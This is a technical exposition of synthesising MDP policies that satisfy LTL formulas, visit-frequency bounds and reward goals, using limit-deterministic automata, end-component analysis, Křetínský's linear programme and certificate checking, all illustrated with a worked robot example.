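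The automaton for this formula never has to choose its next state. No Büchi automaton without such choices can recognise FG ¬dock, "from some point on, never dock again", because the steps so far never show whether the last visit has happened. Křetínský therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton starts in one part and may jump once to a second, which contains all the accepting states and leaves no further choices. For FG ¬dock, the jump commits the automaton to there being no more dock visits, and any later visit sends it to a rejecting trap. In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action for the policy.

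Leaving such choices to the policy is safe only if making them correctly doesn't require information about the future. Suppose an automaton has to guess the result of a fair coin toss beforehand and accepts if the guess is right. For each result, some sequence of choices leads to acceptance, so the true probability of acceptance is 1, but no policy can guess correctly with probability above 1/2. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if this loss of probability can't occur in any finite MDP. Křetínský relies on a translation from LTL that produces limit-deterministic automata with this property.

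In the worst case, the automaton's number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Weinhuber and colleagues found a construction that is only singly exponential for formulas of the form GF φ, where a finite stretch of the run is enough to confirm φ. The coffee formula has this form, and so does "again and again, a happens and b happens exactly ten steps later". For the second formula, a deterministic automaton has to track at which of the last ten steps a happened, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The new automaton lets the policy pick one occurrence of a, counts ten steps, and starts again if b doesn't appear. It has 11 states, and the program built it in 0.09 seconds. With Owl, a leading translation tool, the automaton for the same formula still had 1,024 states after Weinhuber and colleagues' general reduction method, and the whole process took 23.67 seconds.

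### Satisfying a formula by reaching the right place

A MEC of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state. If the automaton is good for MDPs, the maximum probability of satisfying φ over all policies equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting MEC.

Suppose first that a policy reaches an accepting MEC with probability p. From then on, it can pick at random among that MEC's own actions. It then visits every state of the MEC infinitely often, including the accepting one, so it satisfies φ with probability at least p.

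For the other direction, under any policy, every run that the automaton accepts visits some accepting state infinitely often. With probability 1, the state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often form an end component, and the MEC containing that component also contains the accepting state. Almost every accepted run therefore reaches an accepting MEC, so the probability of acceptance can't exceed the probability of reaching one.

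This turns a requirement about infinite behaviour into a requirement to reach certain states. A constraint P(φ) ≥ θ is feasible exactly when θ is at most this maximum. If the hall's left-hand door led to the quarry 30% of the time, the robot could achieve a P(GF dock) of at most 0.7.

Voloshin and colleagues build their policies in the same two parts, one for reaching an accepting MEC and one for staying there. Their algorithm first removes any action that could leave the MEC for a state where the formula fails. It would remove an action with a 1% chance of ending in the ditch, whatever its reward.

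### When the MEC also contains forbidden states

The standard approach used to rely on deterministic Rabin automata, which involve no choices but have a more complicated acceptance condition. This condition consists of pairs (F, E) of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits F infinitely often and from some point on stays inside E.

Suppose the robot must keep returning to the workshop but eventually stop docking, written GF workshop ∧ FG ¬dock. Here F contains the workshop and E is everything except the dock. The robot can satisfy this requirement by working for ever. But the MEC that contains the workshop also contains the dock, so a test that accepts only MECs without forbidden states would wrongly report that the requirement is impossible. The accepting end component, the workshop with "work", lies inside this MEC. To find it, an algorithm has to take each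 pair, delete its forbidden states, compute the MECs of what is left, and look for one that contains a state from F.

A limit-deterministic automaton makes this second search unnecessary. After the jump, the action "leave" leads to the rejecting trap, so the workshop with the action "work" is already a MEC of the product.

Requirements that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. In the workshop–dock MEC, the robot can satisfy GF dock with probability 1, or FG ¬dock with probability 1, but no run satisfies both. With Rabin conditions, an algorithm may have to try every combination of one pair from each requirement. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that deciding whether some end component satisfies all the requirements is NP-complete. In practice the number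 of requirements is usually small, and for a fixed number the running time is polynomial in the size of the product.

### Which frequencies are possible

Once the robot reaches a MEC, whether it can satisfy a formula is determined, but whether it meets a bound on time shares also depends on how it divides its time there. For a MEC C, let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which a run in C takes action a in state s. These shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. The points that meet these linear conditions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

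In the workshop–dock MEC, w, l and d are the shares of "work", "leave" and "return". They must satisfy w + l + d = 1 and l = d, so the polytope is a line segment from constant work (1, 0, 0) to constant shuttling (0, ½, ½). In the quarry, the polytope is a single point because the robot can only dig.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for every point in a MEC's polytope, some policy achieves it exactly on almost every run, even if the point describes two loops with no travel between them. For example, suppose the robot has a new action, "charge", which keeps it at the dock. The point with half the time on "work", half on "charge" and none on travel satisfies the balance conditions, although the robot has to travel to do both. The robot can achieve this point by working for one step and charging for one, then doing two of each, then three of each, and so on. The share of time spent travelling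 then tends to zero, and the other two shares each converge to one half. If the blocks grew too fast, the shares would not converge.

Across the whole MDP, a policy can only mix the MECs it can reach. If a run ends in MEC C with probability p(C), the overall frequencies are the sum over all MECs C of p(C) times a point in C's polytope. In the original example, the robot can choose any probability of going left. So when its dock share and average reward converge, they lie in a triangle with corners (0, 20) for digging, (0, 10) for working and (½, 0) for shuttling. Requiring GF dock with probability 1 rules out the quarry, which leaves the edge between the last two corners.

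A set of requirements can fail for several reasons.

| Requirement on the robot | Why no policy meets it |
|---|---|
| hall share ≥ 0.01 | The hall is in no MEC, so its long-run share is 0. |
| dock share ≥ 0.6 | The workshop–dock MEC allows at most 0.5. |
| dock share ≥ 0.1 and quarry share ≥ 0.9 | At least 20% of runs would have to go left, and at least 90% right. |
| P(GF dock) ≥ 0.9 and quarry share ≥ 0.2 | At least 90% of runs would have to go left, and at least 20% right. |
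| P(FG ¬dock) ≥ 1 and dock share ≥ 0.1 | A run that stops docking has a dock share of 0. |

Chance can tighten these limits. With the faulty left-hand door, at most 70% of runs reach the workshop, so the dock share can't exceed 0.35.

A formula can also restrict frequencies inside a MEC, but the restriction appears only in the product. Under the earlier rule G(dock → XX ¬dock), the robot can't head straight back to the dock after a visit, so the accepting MEC of the product allows only "work" then. The shortest permitted cycle is return, work, leave, which lowers the largest possible dock share from ½ to ⅓. A dock share of at least 0.4 is therefore feasible without the rule but infeasible if the rule must hold with probability 1. If a share θ of the runs must obey the rule and the rest may break it, the average dock share can be as high as θ/3 + (1 − θ)/2, so 0.4 is possible for θ up to 0.6.

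Inside an accepting MEC of the product, the requirement to keep visiting an accepting state never makes a frequency bound infeasible, because a policy can make these visits less and less often, as with the dock visits earlier.

### Shrinking each MEC to a point

When the constraints involve only formulas, an algorithm can replace each MEC by a single state after determining which formulas the robot can satisfy there, because the movements inside the MEC no longer matter. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) gives a procedure that keeps one state of the MEC, attaches all arrows entering or leaving the MEC to that state, and deletes the other states.

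Collapsing also prevents an error in calculating the probability of reaching a target. Standard methods calculate this probability by solving an equation at each state, which sets the state's value equal to the expected value after the best action. For reaching the dock from the quarry, the equation is v(quarry) = v(quarry). Every number solves it, so a method that starts from an upper estimate of 1 stays at 1, although the correct probability is 0. The same error can occur in any end component from which the target can't be reached.

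Baier and colleagues add final states to the collapsed MDP. For every set of formulas that the robot can satisfy together in a MEC, the collapsed state gets an action that leads to a final state labelled with that set. For example, the collapsed workshop–dock state has one action for GF dock and another for FG ¬dock, but none for both, while the quarry has an action only for FG ¬dock. To satisfy P(GF dock) ≥ 0.25 and P(FG ¬dock) ≥ 0.75, the robot can go left with probability 0.25 and keep returning to the dock, and otherwise go right. Raising either bound makes the query infeasible, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Baier and colleagues prove that such a query has the same answer in the collapsed MDP as in the full product.

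Wagner and colleagues use the same idea when one set of states must recur with at least a given probability and another should recur with the highest possible probability. After the collapse, both become probabilities of reaching final states.

The collapsed MDP can't express bounds on time shares, because it no longer records how the robot divides its time between the workshop and the dock. A linear programme for the combined problem has to represent the frequencies inside each MEC as well as the probability of ending there.

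### Checking the answer without trusting the program

Software that performs these steps can contain bugs, which matters if someone relies on its answer about a safety-critical system. Baier and colleagues had their program produce a certificate with each answer, so that a much simpler program can check the answer.

To certify an end component, the program picks a reference state and gives every state two numbers. The first is used to check that the state can reach the reference state, because every state other than the reference must have an action that stays in the set and might lead to a state with a smaller number. The second is used in the same way to check that the reference state can reach that state. For the workshop and dock, with the workshop as reference, both numbers are 0 for the workshop and 1 for the dock.

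These numbers don't show that the component is maximal, so the program also ranks the collapsed states so that every action leaving one of them has some chance of leading to a lower rank. The hall can have rank 1 and the two MECs rank 0. If several collapsed states belonged to one larger end component, the lowest-ranked of them would need an action leading to the others without leaving the component. That action would also need some chance of reaching a lower rank, which no state in the component has. For example, if a faulty program listed the workshop and the dock as separate MECs, "leave" would require the workshop to rank above the dock and "return" would require the opposite, so no valid ranking would exist. A simple graph search finds the ranks, whereas earlier certificates needed a linear programme or repeated numerical approximation for this step.

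A full certificate that a query holds also includes an end component for each combination of formulas that the policy uses, and the expected number of times the policy takes each action in the collapsed MDP. A checker substitutes these numbers into a set of linear inequalities. If the query fails, the program certifies the opposite statement, which requires proving that certain combinations of formulas hold in no end component. This proof can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. Short proofs are unlikely to exist in general because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

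Baier and colleagues tested the MEC certificates on 167 benchmark models. For about 88% of them, certification added less than 25% to the running time. For a few models with more than 15 million states or a great many MECs, it nearly doubled the running time or exceeded the ten-minute limit. They also tested 165 queries with several formulas. Many took at most twice as long with certificates, but a few took much longer. Certifying a decomposition thus seems to add little time for most models. The added time for a query is harder to predict because it depends on the MECs of the product, and therefore on the automaton.

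They also looked for the smallest part of a system that satisfies a query by itself, which can help an engineer understand the result. For systems without choices, they could use a smaller type of automaton. One test used a ring of seven processes that pass tokens around until only one token is left, with a formula about the situation k steps before that. At k = 12, the search ran out of time with the deterministic automaton, which had 4,098 states, but took 110 seconds with the smaller type, which had 14.

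These certificates cover only the probabilities of formulas, but the balance equations allow similar checks for bounds on time shares. Substituting w = 0.6 and l = d = 0.2 into them confirms that a dock share of 0.2 is possible in the workshop–dock MEC. A share of 0.6 is impossible because l = d, w + l + d = 1 and w ≥ 0 together give 2d ≤ 1, so d is at most 0.5.

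## How can reward, a formula and visit frequencies be solved together?

A run of the product MDP eventually enters one MEC and stays there. Křetínský describes the phases before and after this point in a single linear programme, which yields the highest possible reward and a policy that achieves it. We use the robot example again, but now require the robot to satisfy GF dock with probability at least 0.9 and spend at least a fifth of its time at the dock.

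### Turning every requirement into an average reward

The programme relies on expressing all three requirements as bounds on long-run averages. Frequency bounds are the easiest to convert. Suppose the robot earns one point for each step it starts at the dock and none for any other step. Its long-run average is then the share of steps it starts at the dock, which must be at least 0.2. An upper bound u on a share becomes a lower bound of −u on the average if each counted step earns −1 instead of 1.

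A formula is harder to convert into a long-run average because it is true or false of a whole run. Awarding a point for each visit to an accepting state fails, since a robot can keep docking, but less and less often, and satisfy GF dock while its average score tends to zero. Awarding a point for every step inside an accepting MEC works, because the expected average then equals the probability of settling in such a MEC, just as the quarry's expected share of time equals the probability of reaching it.

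For GF dock, the automaton only has to record whether the robot is at the dock. The product therefore has the same four states as the original MDP, and of its two MECs only the workshop with the dock is accepting. Each action now has three rewards:

| Action | Pay | Points for the formula | Points for the dock share |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| work | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| leave | 0 | 1 | 0 |
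| return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dig | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Required average | as high as possible | at least 0.9 | at least 0.2 |

Chatterjee and colleagues had already solved problems with several long-run averages, though without formulas or frequency bounds, and Křetínský's programme builds on theirs.

A robot that works forever scores a full point per step on the formula but never docks, so the policy still has to include visits to the dock.

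### The seven constraints

Křetínský gives every action a name that occurs in only one state, so the action alone identifies the state-action pair. Let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s. A policy travels until some step at which it commits itself to its current MEC. This step is the switch, and it can come later than the first visit to a MEC, because a policy may pass through one MEC on the way to another. There are three kinds of unknown, none of which may be negative:

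- y(a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a before the switch,
- z(s), the probability that the switch happens in state s,
- x(a), the long-run frequency of action a.

The programme maximises Σ x(a) r(a), where r(a) is the reward for action a, subject to these constraints:

1. For every state s, Σ y(a) P(s | a), plus 1 if s is the starting state, equals z(s) plus the sum of y(a) over the actions available in s.
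2. The sum of z(s) over all states in MECs is 1.
3. For every MEC C, the sum of z(s) over the states of C equals the sum of x(a) over the actions of C.
4. For every state s, Σ x(a) P(s | a) equals the sum of x(a) over the actions available in s.
5. The sum of x(a) over all actions outside accepting MECs is at most 1 − θ.
6. For every frequency bound (p, ℓ, u), the sum of x(a) over the actions available in states labelled p lies between ℓ and u.
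7. If there is a reward threshold R, Σ x(a) r(a) ≥ R.

Constraint 1 requires the expected number of arrivals in each state during the travel phase to equal the expected number of departures, counting the switch as a departure. An example from Chatterjee and colleagues can be applied to a robot in a hall whose left-hand door sticks half the time, leaving the robot in the hall. The robot tries the left-hand door with probability 0.4. If the door sticks, the robot goes right. The expected number of attempts is 0.4 for the left-hand door and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for the right-hand door. The robot starts in the hall once and returns there 0.2 times on average, which matches the 1.2 departures. (Their paper prints 5/6 for the second count, but its series adds up to 4/5.) A memoryless robot that chooses left a third of the time has the same expected counts and reaches the workshop with the same probability,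 0.2.

Constraint 2 makes the policy commit to a MEC with probability 1. Křetínský calls it redundant, but in this form of the programme it isn't. Without it, the robot could "switch" in the hall, because setting z(hall) = 1 and every other unknown to zero satisfies constraints 1, 3, 4 and 5. If every reward were negative, this empty solution would look optimal. Constraint 2 is redundant in an older form of the programme, which replaces z in constraint 1 with the sum of x(a) over the state's actions, because constraint 4 then forces the hall's term to zero.

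Constraint 4 is the balance condition for long-run frequencies. It also forces x(a) = 0 for every action outside the MECs, because a long-run flow can't leave a group of states without coming back.

The long-run balance equations alone don't determine where runs settle. In a small example from Velasquez and colleagues, a process moves from its starting state to one trap with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, so the traps' true long-run shares are 0.6 and 0.4. But each trap's balance equation only equates its share with itself, so any two shares that add up to 1 satisfy the equations. Velasquez and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only policies that settle in a single group of states. In Křetínský's programme, constraint 1 gives the traps switching probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and constraint 3 sets their long-run frequencies to the same values.

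Constraints 5 to 7 express the three requirements as averages. Constraint 5 bounds the time outside accepting MECs instead of the time inside them, which is equivalent because the frequencies sum to 1.

### Solving the robot's programme

The robot's programme has sixteen unknowns, but two numbers determine the reward. Let p be the probability of going left and d the dock share. The robot digs with frequency 1 − p, takes "leave" and "return" with frequency d each, and works for the remaining p − 2d. Its average reward is

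10(p − 2d) + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p − 20d.

Both p and d lower the reward, so each should be as small as the requirements allow. The formula requires p ≥ 0.9 and the frequency bound requires d ≥ 0.2. The best reward is therefore 20 − 9 − 4 = 7, with

- y(left) = 0.9 and y(right) = 0.1,
- z(workshop) = 0.9 and z(quarry) = 0.1,
- x(work) = 0.5, x(leave) = x(return) = 0.2 and x(dig) = 0.1,

and zero for everything else. Substituting these values checks every constraint:

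| Constraint | For the robot | With these values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, hall | 1 = y(left) + y(right) + z(hall) | 1 = 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 |
| 1, workshop | y(left) + y(work) + y(return) = y(work) + y(leave) + z(workshop) | 0.9 = 0.9 |
| 1, dock | y(leave) = y(return) + z(dock) | 0 = 0 |
| 1, quarry | y(right) + y(dig) = y(dig) + z(quarry) | 0.1 = 0.1 |
| 2 | z(workshop) + z(dock) + z(quarry) = 1 | 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1 |
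| 3, workshop and dock | z(workshop) + z(dock) = x(work) + x(leave) + x(return) | 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 |
| 3, quarry | z(quarry) = x(dig) | 0.1 = 0.1 |
| 4, hall | 0 = x(left) + x(right) | 0 = 0 |
| 4, workshop | x(left) + x(work) + x(return) = x(work) + x(leave) | 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 4, dock | x(leave) = x(return) | 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 4, quarry | x(right) + x(dig) = x(dig) | 0.1 = 0.1 |
| 5 | x(left) + x(right) + x(dig) ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 ≤ 0.1 |
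| 6 | 0.2 ≤ x(return) ≤ 1 | 0.2 ≤ 0.2 ≤ 1 |
| 7 | 10 x(work) + 20 x(dig) ≥ R | 5 + 2 = 7, so any R up to 7 |

Anyone can repeat this check without trusting the solver, but it relies on the list of MECs being correct. That list can be checked using the certificates of Baier and colleagues.

The frequencies are averages over all runs. On a run that goes left, the robot works 5/9 of the time and spends 2/9 of it at the dock, for an average reward of about 5.56. It can do this by leaving the workshop with probability 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 at each step there. A run that goes right earns 20 per step, so the average over all runs is again 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 7.

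### Why no policy can do better

Křetínský proves the programme correct by showing that every policy that meets the requirements gives a solution, and every solution gives such a policy.

Because the automaton is good for MDPs, for any policy that meets the requirements there is a policy in the product that makes the same moves and times the automaton's jump so that the run settles in an accepting MEC with probability at least θ. The natural choice for x(a) is the long-run frequency of action a.

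That frequency may not exist. For the earlier robot, which alternates ever longer blocks of work and shuttling, the share of work tends to 11/12 when measured at the ends of the working blocks and to 1/12 when measured at the ends of the shuttling blocks. The proof therefore picks a sequence of times along which the frequency of every action converges, and uses those limits for x. Such a sequence always exists because one can choose times at which the first action's frequency converges, then keep only some of them so that the second action's frequency converges too, and so on for the remaining actions.

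These limits satisfy the constraints on x:

- Over a long stretch, a process enters each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one, so constraint 4 holds in the limit.
- At least a share θ of the runs settle in accepting MECs, which gives constraint 5.
- Each limit for a label lies between the lowest and highest values that its average keeps returning to. The policy already keeps both of these within [ℓ, u], so constraint 6 holds.
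- The expected reward counts the lowest recurring average on each run, so the reward computed from x is at least as high. For the alternating robot, it is much higher if the chosen times are the ends of the working blocks.

The expected counts y(a) may be infinite, because a policy can delay its switch so long that the average delay is infinite. Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by replacing the travel phase with a memoryless one that commits to each MEC with the same probability as the original. The new counts are finite and satisfy constraints 1 to 3.

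Every policy that meets the requirements therefore corresponds to a solution with at least as much reward, so no such policy can achieve more reward than the programme's maximum. For the robot, the limit of 7 applies even to policies that use randomness and unlimited memory.

### From the numbers back to a policy

The other half of the proof builds a policy from a solution. Before the switch, the policy in state s takes action a with probability y(a)/T(s) and switches with probability z(s)/T(s), where T(s) is z(s) plus the sum of y over the actions available in s. The robot goes left with probability 0.9 and switches as soon as it reaches the workshop or the quarry.

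After switching in a MEC C, the policy should take each action a of C with frequency x(a) divided by the sum of x over C. If the actions with positive frequency connect all the states of C, the policy can achieve this by choosing each state's actions with probabilities proportional to x(a). The robot's leaving probability of 2/7 is an example of such a probability.

This method can fail when some frequencies are zero. Suppose the robot must satisfy the formula with probability 0.9, but no dock share is required. The best solution is x(work) = 0.9 and x(dig) = 0.1, with a reward of 11. A robot that chooses its actions in proportion to these numbers never docks, so it violates the formula even though the numbers satisfy every constraint.

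Chatterjee and colleagues fix this by mixing in some of the frequencies of a policy that picks every action at random. In the workshop and dock, random choices give frequencies of 1/3 each to "work", "leave" and "return". Any weighted average of two solutions to the balance equations is also a solution, so the robot can give these frequencies a weight of 3% and constant work a weight of 97%. It then works 98% of the time and docks 1% of the time. With probability 1 it docks infinitely often, and it loses only a little reward. Slowly reducing the weight of the random part removes this loss, as with the ever rarer dock visits, but requires unbounded memory.

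Constraint 3 connects the two phases. The policy commits to C with probability equal to the sum of x over C, then takes action a for a fraction of the time equal to x(a) divided by that sum. Multiplying the two gives x(a), so the policy satisfies constraints 6 and 7, just as the values x do. By constraint 5, at least a share θ of the runs settle in accepting MECs. In each such run, the policy visits every state of the MEC it settles in infinitely often, so these runs satisfy the formula with probability 1.

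Xuan and Wang also use policies that switch. In their problem, both the objective and the constraint are co-safe formulas, which can be confirmed from a finite stretch of the run. They build their policies from a memoryless policy for each separate formula and prove that an optimal policy of this kind exists. They then find it with a linear programme.

### Why the MECs can't be solved one at a time

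The robot example shows what goes wrong if we find the best behaviour in each MEC separately and then decide how often to go to each one, although this may seem simpler.

| Rule for each MEC | Result | Best reward after combining |
|---|---|---|
| earn as much as possible | the robot never docks | none: the dock share is 0 |
| dock as much as possible | the robot only shuttles in the workshop–dock MEC | 2 |
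| reach a dock share of 0.2 in every MEC | the quarry fails, so the robot always goes left | 6 |
| all MECs together | a dock share of 2/9 in the workshop–dock MEC | 7 |

The right dock share, 2/9, is 0.2 divided by 0.9, the probability that the robot goes left. If the formula only had to hold with probability 0.5, the robot would go left half the time and need a dock share of 0.4 on those runs. The right share therefore can't be determined from the workshop–dock MEC alone.

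Separate calculations could keep a list of options for each MEC instead of a single answer. The workshop and dock need only two options, constant work and constant shuttling, but larger MECs can need far more. With two actions in each of 30 states, there can be about a billion deterministic memoryless policies, and each may add a corner to the polytope of possible frequencies. The linear programme describes the same polytope with one balance equation per state, without listing its corners.

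The separate method does work for some problems. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an earlier method for requiring that, with a given probability, a run's average rewards all exceed their thresholds. One linear programme per MEC determines whether a policy can exceed the thresholds there, and another maximises the probability of reaching a MEC that passes. Each run settles in one MEC, so each MEC can pass or fail by itself. The method stops working when the problem includes an average over all runs, such as the robot's expected reward or its dock share, because runs in one MEC can then make up for runs in another. Křetínský also allows separate checks when the policy has to settle in a single group of states. The robot would then have to go left every time, and its best reward would be 6.

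Using one programme also makes it easy to swap the objective with a constraint. To find the highest probability of satisfying GF dock with a dock share of at least 0.2 and a reward of at least 8, the solver maximises the frequency inside accepting MECs and keeps the reward requirement as constraint 7. Because the reward is 20 − 10p − 20d and d is at least 0.2, p can be at most 0.8.

### Further requirements at the price of one more line

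An extra reward with its own threshold adds another copy of constraint 7 and no new unknowns. A minimum frequency for accepting states also adds only a constraint, and it rules out policies that visit those states ever more rarely. For a visit at least once every f steps on average, the constraint is that the x(a) of accepting states add up to at least 1/f. Křetínský also gives a separate version of this constraint for each accepting MEC, so that frequent visits in one MEC can't make up for rare visits in another.

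Frequency bounds can also apply to the automaton's states, which partly makes up for the rule that bounds apply only to labels. In the office and coffee-room example, a lower bound on the frequency of the automaton's state "done" requires the robot to complete the trip at least that often. A full round takes at least four steps, two in each direction through the corridor, so the bound can be as high as 1/4. A bound on coffee-room visits would be weaker, because the robot could meet it by moving back and forth between the corridor and the coffee room. Křetínský notes that the standard translation from LTL marks such moments of progress for the recurring parts of a formula, so a designer doesn't have to find them by hand.

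### How hard the problem is

The programme has two unknowns for each action of the product and one for each state. Frequency bounds and reward thresholds add constraints but no unknowns. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time, so the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton.

The difficulty is in getting from the formula to the automaton:

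| Form of the specification | Time to solve, for a fixed MDP |
|---|---|
| limit-deterministic Büchi automaton | polynomial |
| Büchi automaton with unrestricted choices | exponential |
| LTL formula | doubly exponential |

For LTL formulas, Křetínský shows that the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time, about 2 to the power 2ⁿ for inputs of size n, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable in that time. The LTL formula alone makes the problem this hard, since deciding whether some policy satisfies the formula with a given probability is already 2-EXPTIME-complete without frequency bounds or rewards.

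Křetínský argues that this worst case rarely matters in practice, because the automata for formulas that people write are usually very small. GF dock, for example, needs only two states. Designers also often want the formula to hold with probability 1. Constraint 5 then sets every frequency outside the accepting MECs to zero, and the solver can delete those unknowns. The argument seems sound for short mission rules, though joining many rules with "and" can still produce a large automaton. The MDP can also be too large, since a model with many interacting parts has a state for every combination of the parts' states.

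### The tool MULTIGAIN 2.0

Bals and colleagues implemented the approach in MULTIGAIN 2.0, which extends an earlier tool for problems with several long-run average rewards. They first released MULTIGAIN 2.0 in February 2024. It runs on top of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models. A user writes the model in PRISM's language and lists the objective and constraints in a query that begins with `multi`.

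Other settings in MULTIGAIN 2.0 restrict the search to memoryless, deterministic or single-group policies. For deterministic policies, the tool uses an integer linear programme from Velasquez and colleagues, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This generally makes the programme much harder to solve. When there are two or three objectives, the tool can also draw their Pareto curve, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

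The tool follows Křetínský's paper except that it uses a Rabin automaton instead of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. He had advised against this because Rabin automata tend to be larger in practice, and because the product needs a separate copy of the relevant parts for each pair in the acceptance condition, with that pair's forbidden states removed. The choice may have been for convenience, since PRISM already translates LTL formulas into Rabin automata.

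Bals and colleagues tested the three-by-three fire-fighting grid and larger grids of up to 128 × 128 cells. If every cell allows four moves, the largest grid has 16,384 states and 65,536 actions. Křetínský's programme for this grid would have about 147,000 unknowns per automaton state. Bals and colleagues also tested up to 500 steady-state constraints at once, which add at most 1,000 inequalities to the programme, and compared the commercial solver Gurobi with the free lp_solve.

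## How much reward does a stricter requirement cost?

The robot's best average reward was 7 when it had to satisfy GF dock with probability 0.9 and spend a fifth of its time at the dock. If its owner needs an average reward of at least 8, no policy meets all three requirements, so the owner has to relax one and needs to know by how much.

The reward per step was 20 − 10p − 20d, for a probability p of going left and a dock share d. Setting both as low as the requirements allow gives

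best reward = 20 − 10θ − 20ℓ, as long as ℓ ≤ θ/2.

Raising θ by one percentage point lowers the reward by 0.1, because it moves one run in a hundred from the quarry, where the reward is 20, to the workshop, where it is 10. Raising the dock share by one percentage point lowers the reward by 0.2, as it did for the robot that started in the workshop. The owner can therefore get a reward of 8 by lowering θ to 0.8, by lowering ℓ to 0.15, or by lowering each half as far, to 0.85 and 0.175.

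The conflict is over how the robot divides its runs between the two MECs. Even with no required dock share, a threshold of R = 15 forces half the runs to end in the quarry, so θ can be at most 0.5.

The two prices also give a short proof that R = 8 was infeasible. Only runs that go left can satisfy GF dock, so every policy has

reward + 10 × P(GF dock) + 20 × dock share ≤ 20.

The owner's requirements add up to at least 8 + 9 + 4 = 21.

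### Where the price changes

With θ fixed at 0.9, the best reward depends on the required dock share as follows.

| Required dock share ℓ | Best reward | How the robot earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 90% of runs work and dock ever more rarely; 10% dig |
| 0.2 | 7 | 90% of runs spend 2/9 of their time at the dock; 10% dig |
| 0.45 | 2 | 90% of runs only shuttle; 10% dig |
| 0.5 | 0 | all runs only shuttle |

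Plotted against ℓ, these values form two line segments that meet at ℓ = 0.45. Up to that point, the robot makes room for dock visits by working less. Each added visit replaces two steps that earn 10 each, so it lowers the reward by 20. At ℓ = 0.45, the robot no longer does any work in the runs where it goes left. To dock more, it has to go left more often, so each added visit replaces two steps of digging that earn 20 each and lowers the reward by 40. Beyond ℓ = 0.45, the best reward is 20 − 40ℓ, and a small change in θ doesn't affect it because the robot already goes left more often than the formula requires.

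The curve for θ also has a corner. With ℓ fixed at 0.2, the best reward stays at 12 until θ reaches 0.4, then falls steadily to 6 at θ = 1. Requiring a satisfaction probability of up to 0.4 does not lower the reward, because the robot already has to go left at least that often to reach its dock share.

Both curves are concave, meaning that they never dip below a straight line between two of their points. This is because policies can be mixed. If a fair coin toss at the start decides which of two policies to follow, the expected reward, the satisfaction probability and the dock share are each halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for the halfway requirements must earn at least as much expected reward as this mixture. A biased coin gives the other points on the line.

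Each equal increase in strictness therefore reduces the maximum reward by at least as much as the one before. The straight line between two known points also gives a lower bound on the maximum reward between them. Since the maximum reward is 11 at ℓ = 0 and 0 at ℓ = 0.5, it must be at least 5.5 at ℓ = 0.25, where the true value is 6.

Formulas don't lie on a numerical scale, so the reward lost to a stricter formula can't be given as a rate per unit. Suppose we add the earlier rule G(dock → XX ¬dock), which forbids two dock visits in quick succession, to GF dock and keep θ at 0.9. Runs that obey the rule can spend at most a third of their time at the dock. The rule doesn't lower the best reward when the required dock share is at most 0.3. At 0.35, it lowers the best reward from 4 to 3, and above 0.35 no policy meets the requirements. Finding such effects requires solving the problem again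 with the new formula.

### Several formulas at once

Computer scientists study such trade-offs as multi-objective model checking. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) studied the problem without rewards. They asked whether a single policy can satisfy each of several formulas with its required probability. In one of their examples, a server has two clients, and each client wants all its requests to be answered eventually. Raising the probability of this for one client may lower it for the other.

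Their smallest example has one decision with three possible actions and two targets to reach.

| Action | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one probability on each axis, the three actions are the corners of the Pareto curve, and random choices between neighbouring corners give the straight segments between them. Switching from a₂ to a₃ gains 0.5 on target 1 and loses 0.3 on target 2, a loss of 0.6 per unit gained. Switching from a₃ to a₁ gains only another 0.1 on target 1 and loses 0.5 on target 2, a loss of 5 per unit gained. For most purposes, a₃ is therefore a good compromise.

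For a fixed list of formulas, Etessami and colleagues proved the following results about the time needed as the MDP grows.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| decide whether some policy reaches the required probabilities, and construct one | polynomial |
| the same, if each requirement is only "probability 1" or "probability above 0" | polynomial, using graph searches alone |
| list every corner of the Pareto curve | more than polynomial in some cases, even with two targets |
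| approximate the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε | polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε |

If LTL formulas are part of the input, the time is doubly exponential in their length, as it is for a single formula.

The third result relies on a known fact about road networks in which every road has two quantities to minimise, such as time and money. The number of routes that are best for some weighting of the two can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Etessami and colleagues turned such a network into an MDP with a red and a blue target. The lower a road's first quantity, the higher the chance of ending in the red target from that road, and likewise for the second quantity and the blue target. Each best route then becomes a corner of the Pareto curve.

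An approximate curve avoids this problem because it can skip corners that lie close together. It is a list of achievable points such that, for every achievable point, some point on the list falls short of it by at most a factor of 1 + ε in each objective. The robot's optimum has a reward of 7, a satisfaction probability of 0.9 and a dock share of 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the list must contain a point with values of at least 6.36, 0.818 and 0.182. Křetínský notes that the same kind of approximation works for his combined problem. Chatterjee and colleagues give a time bound for long-run averages that is exponential in the number of objectives, so the method suits a few requirements better than dozens.

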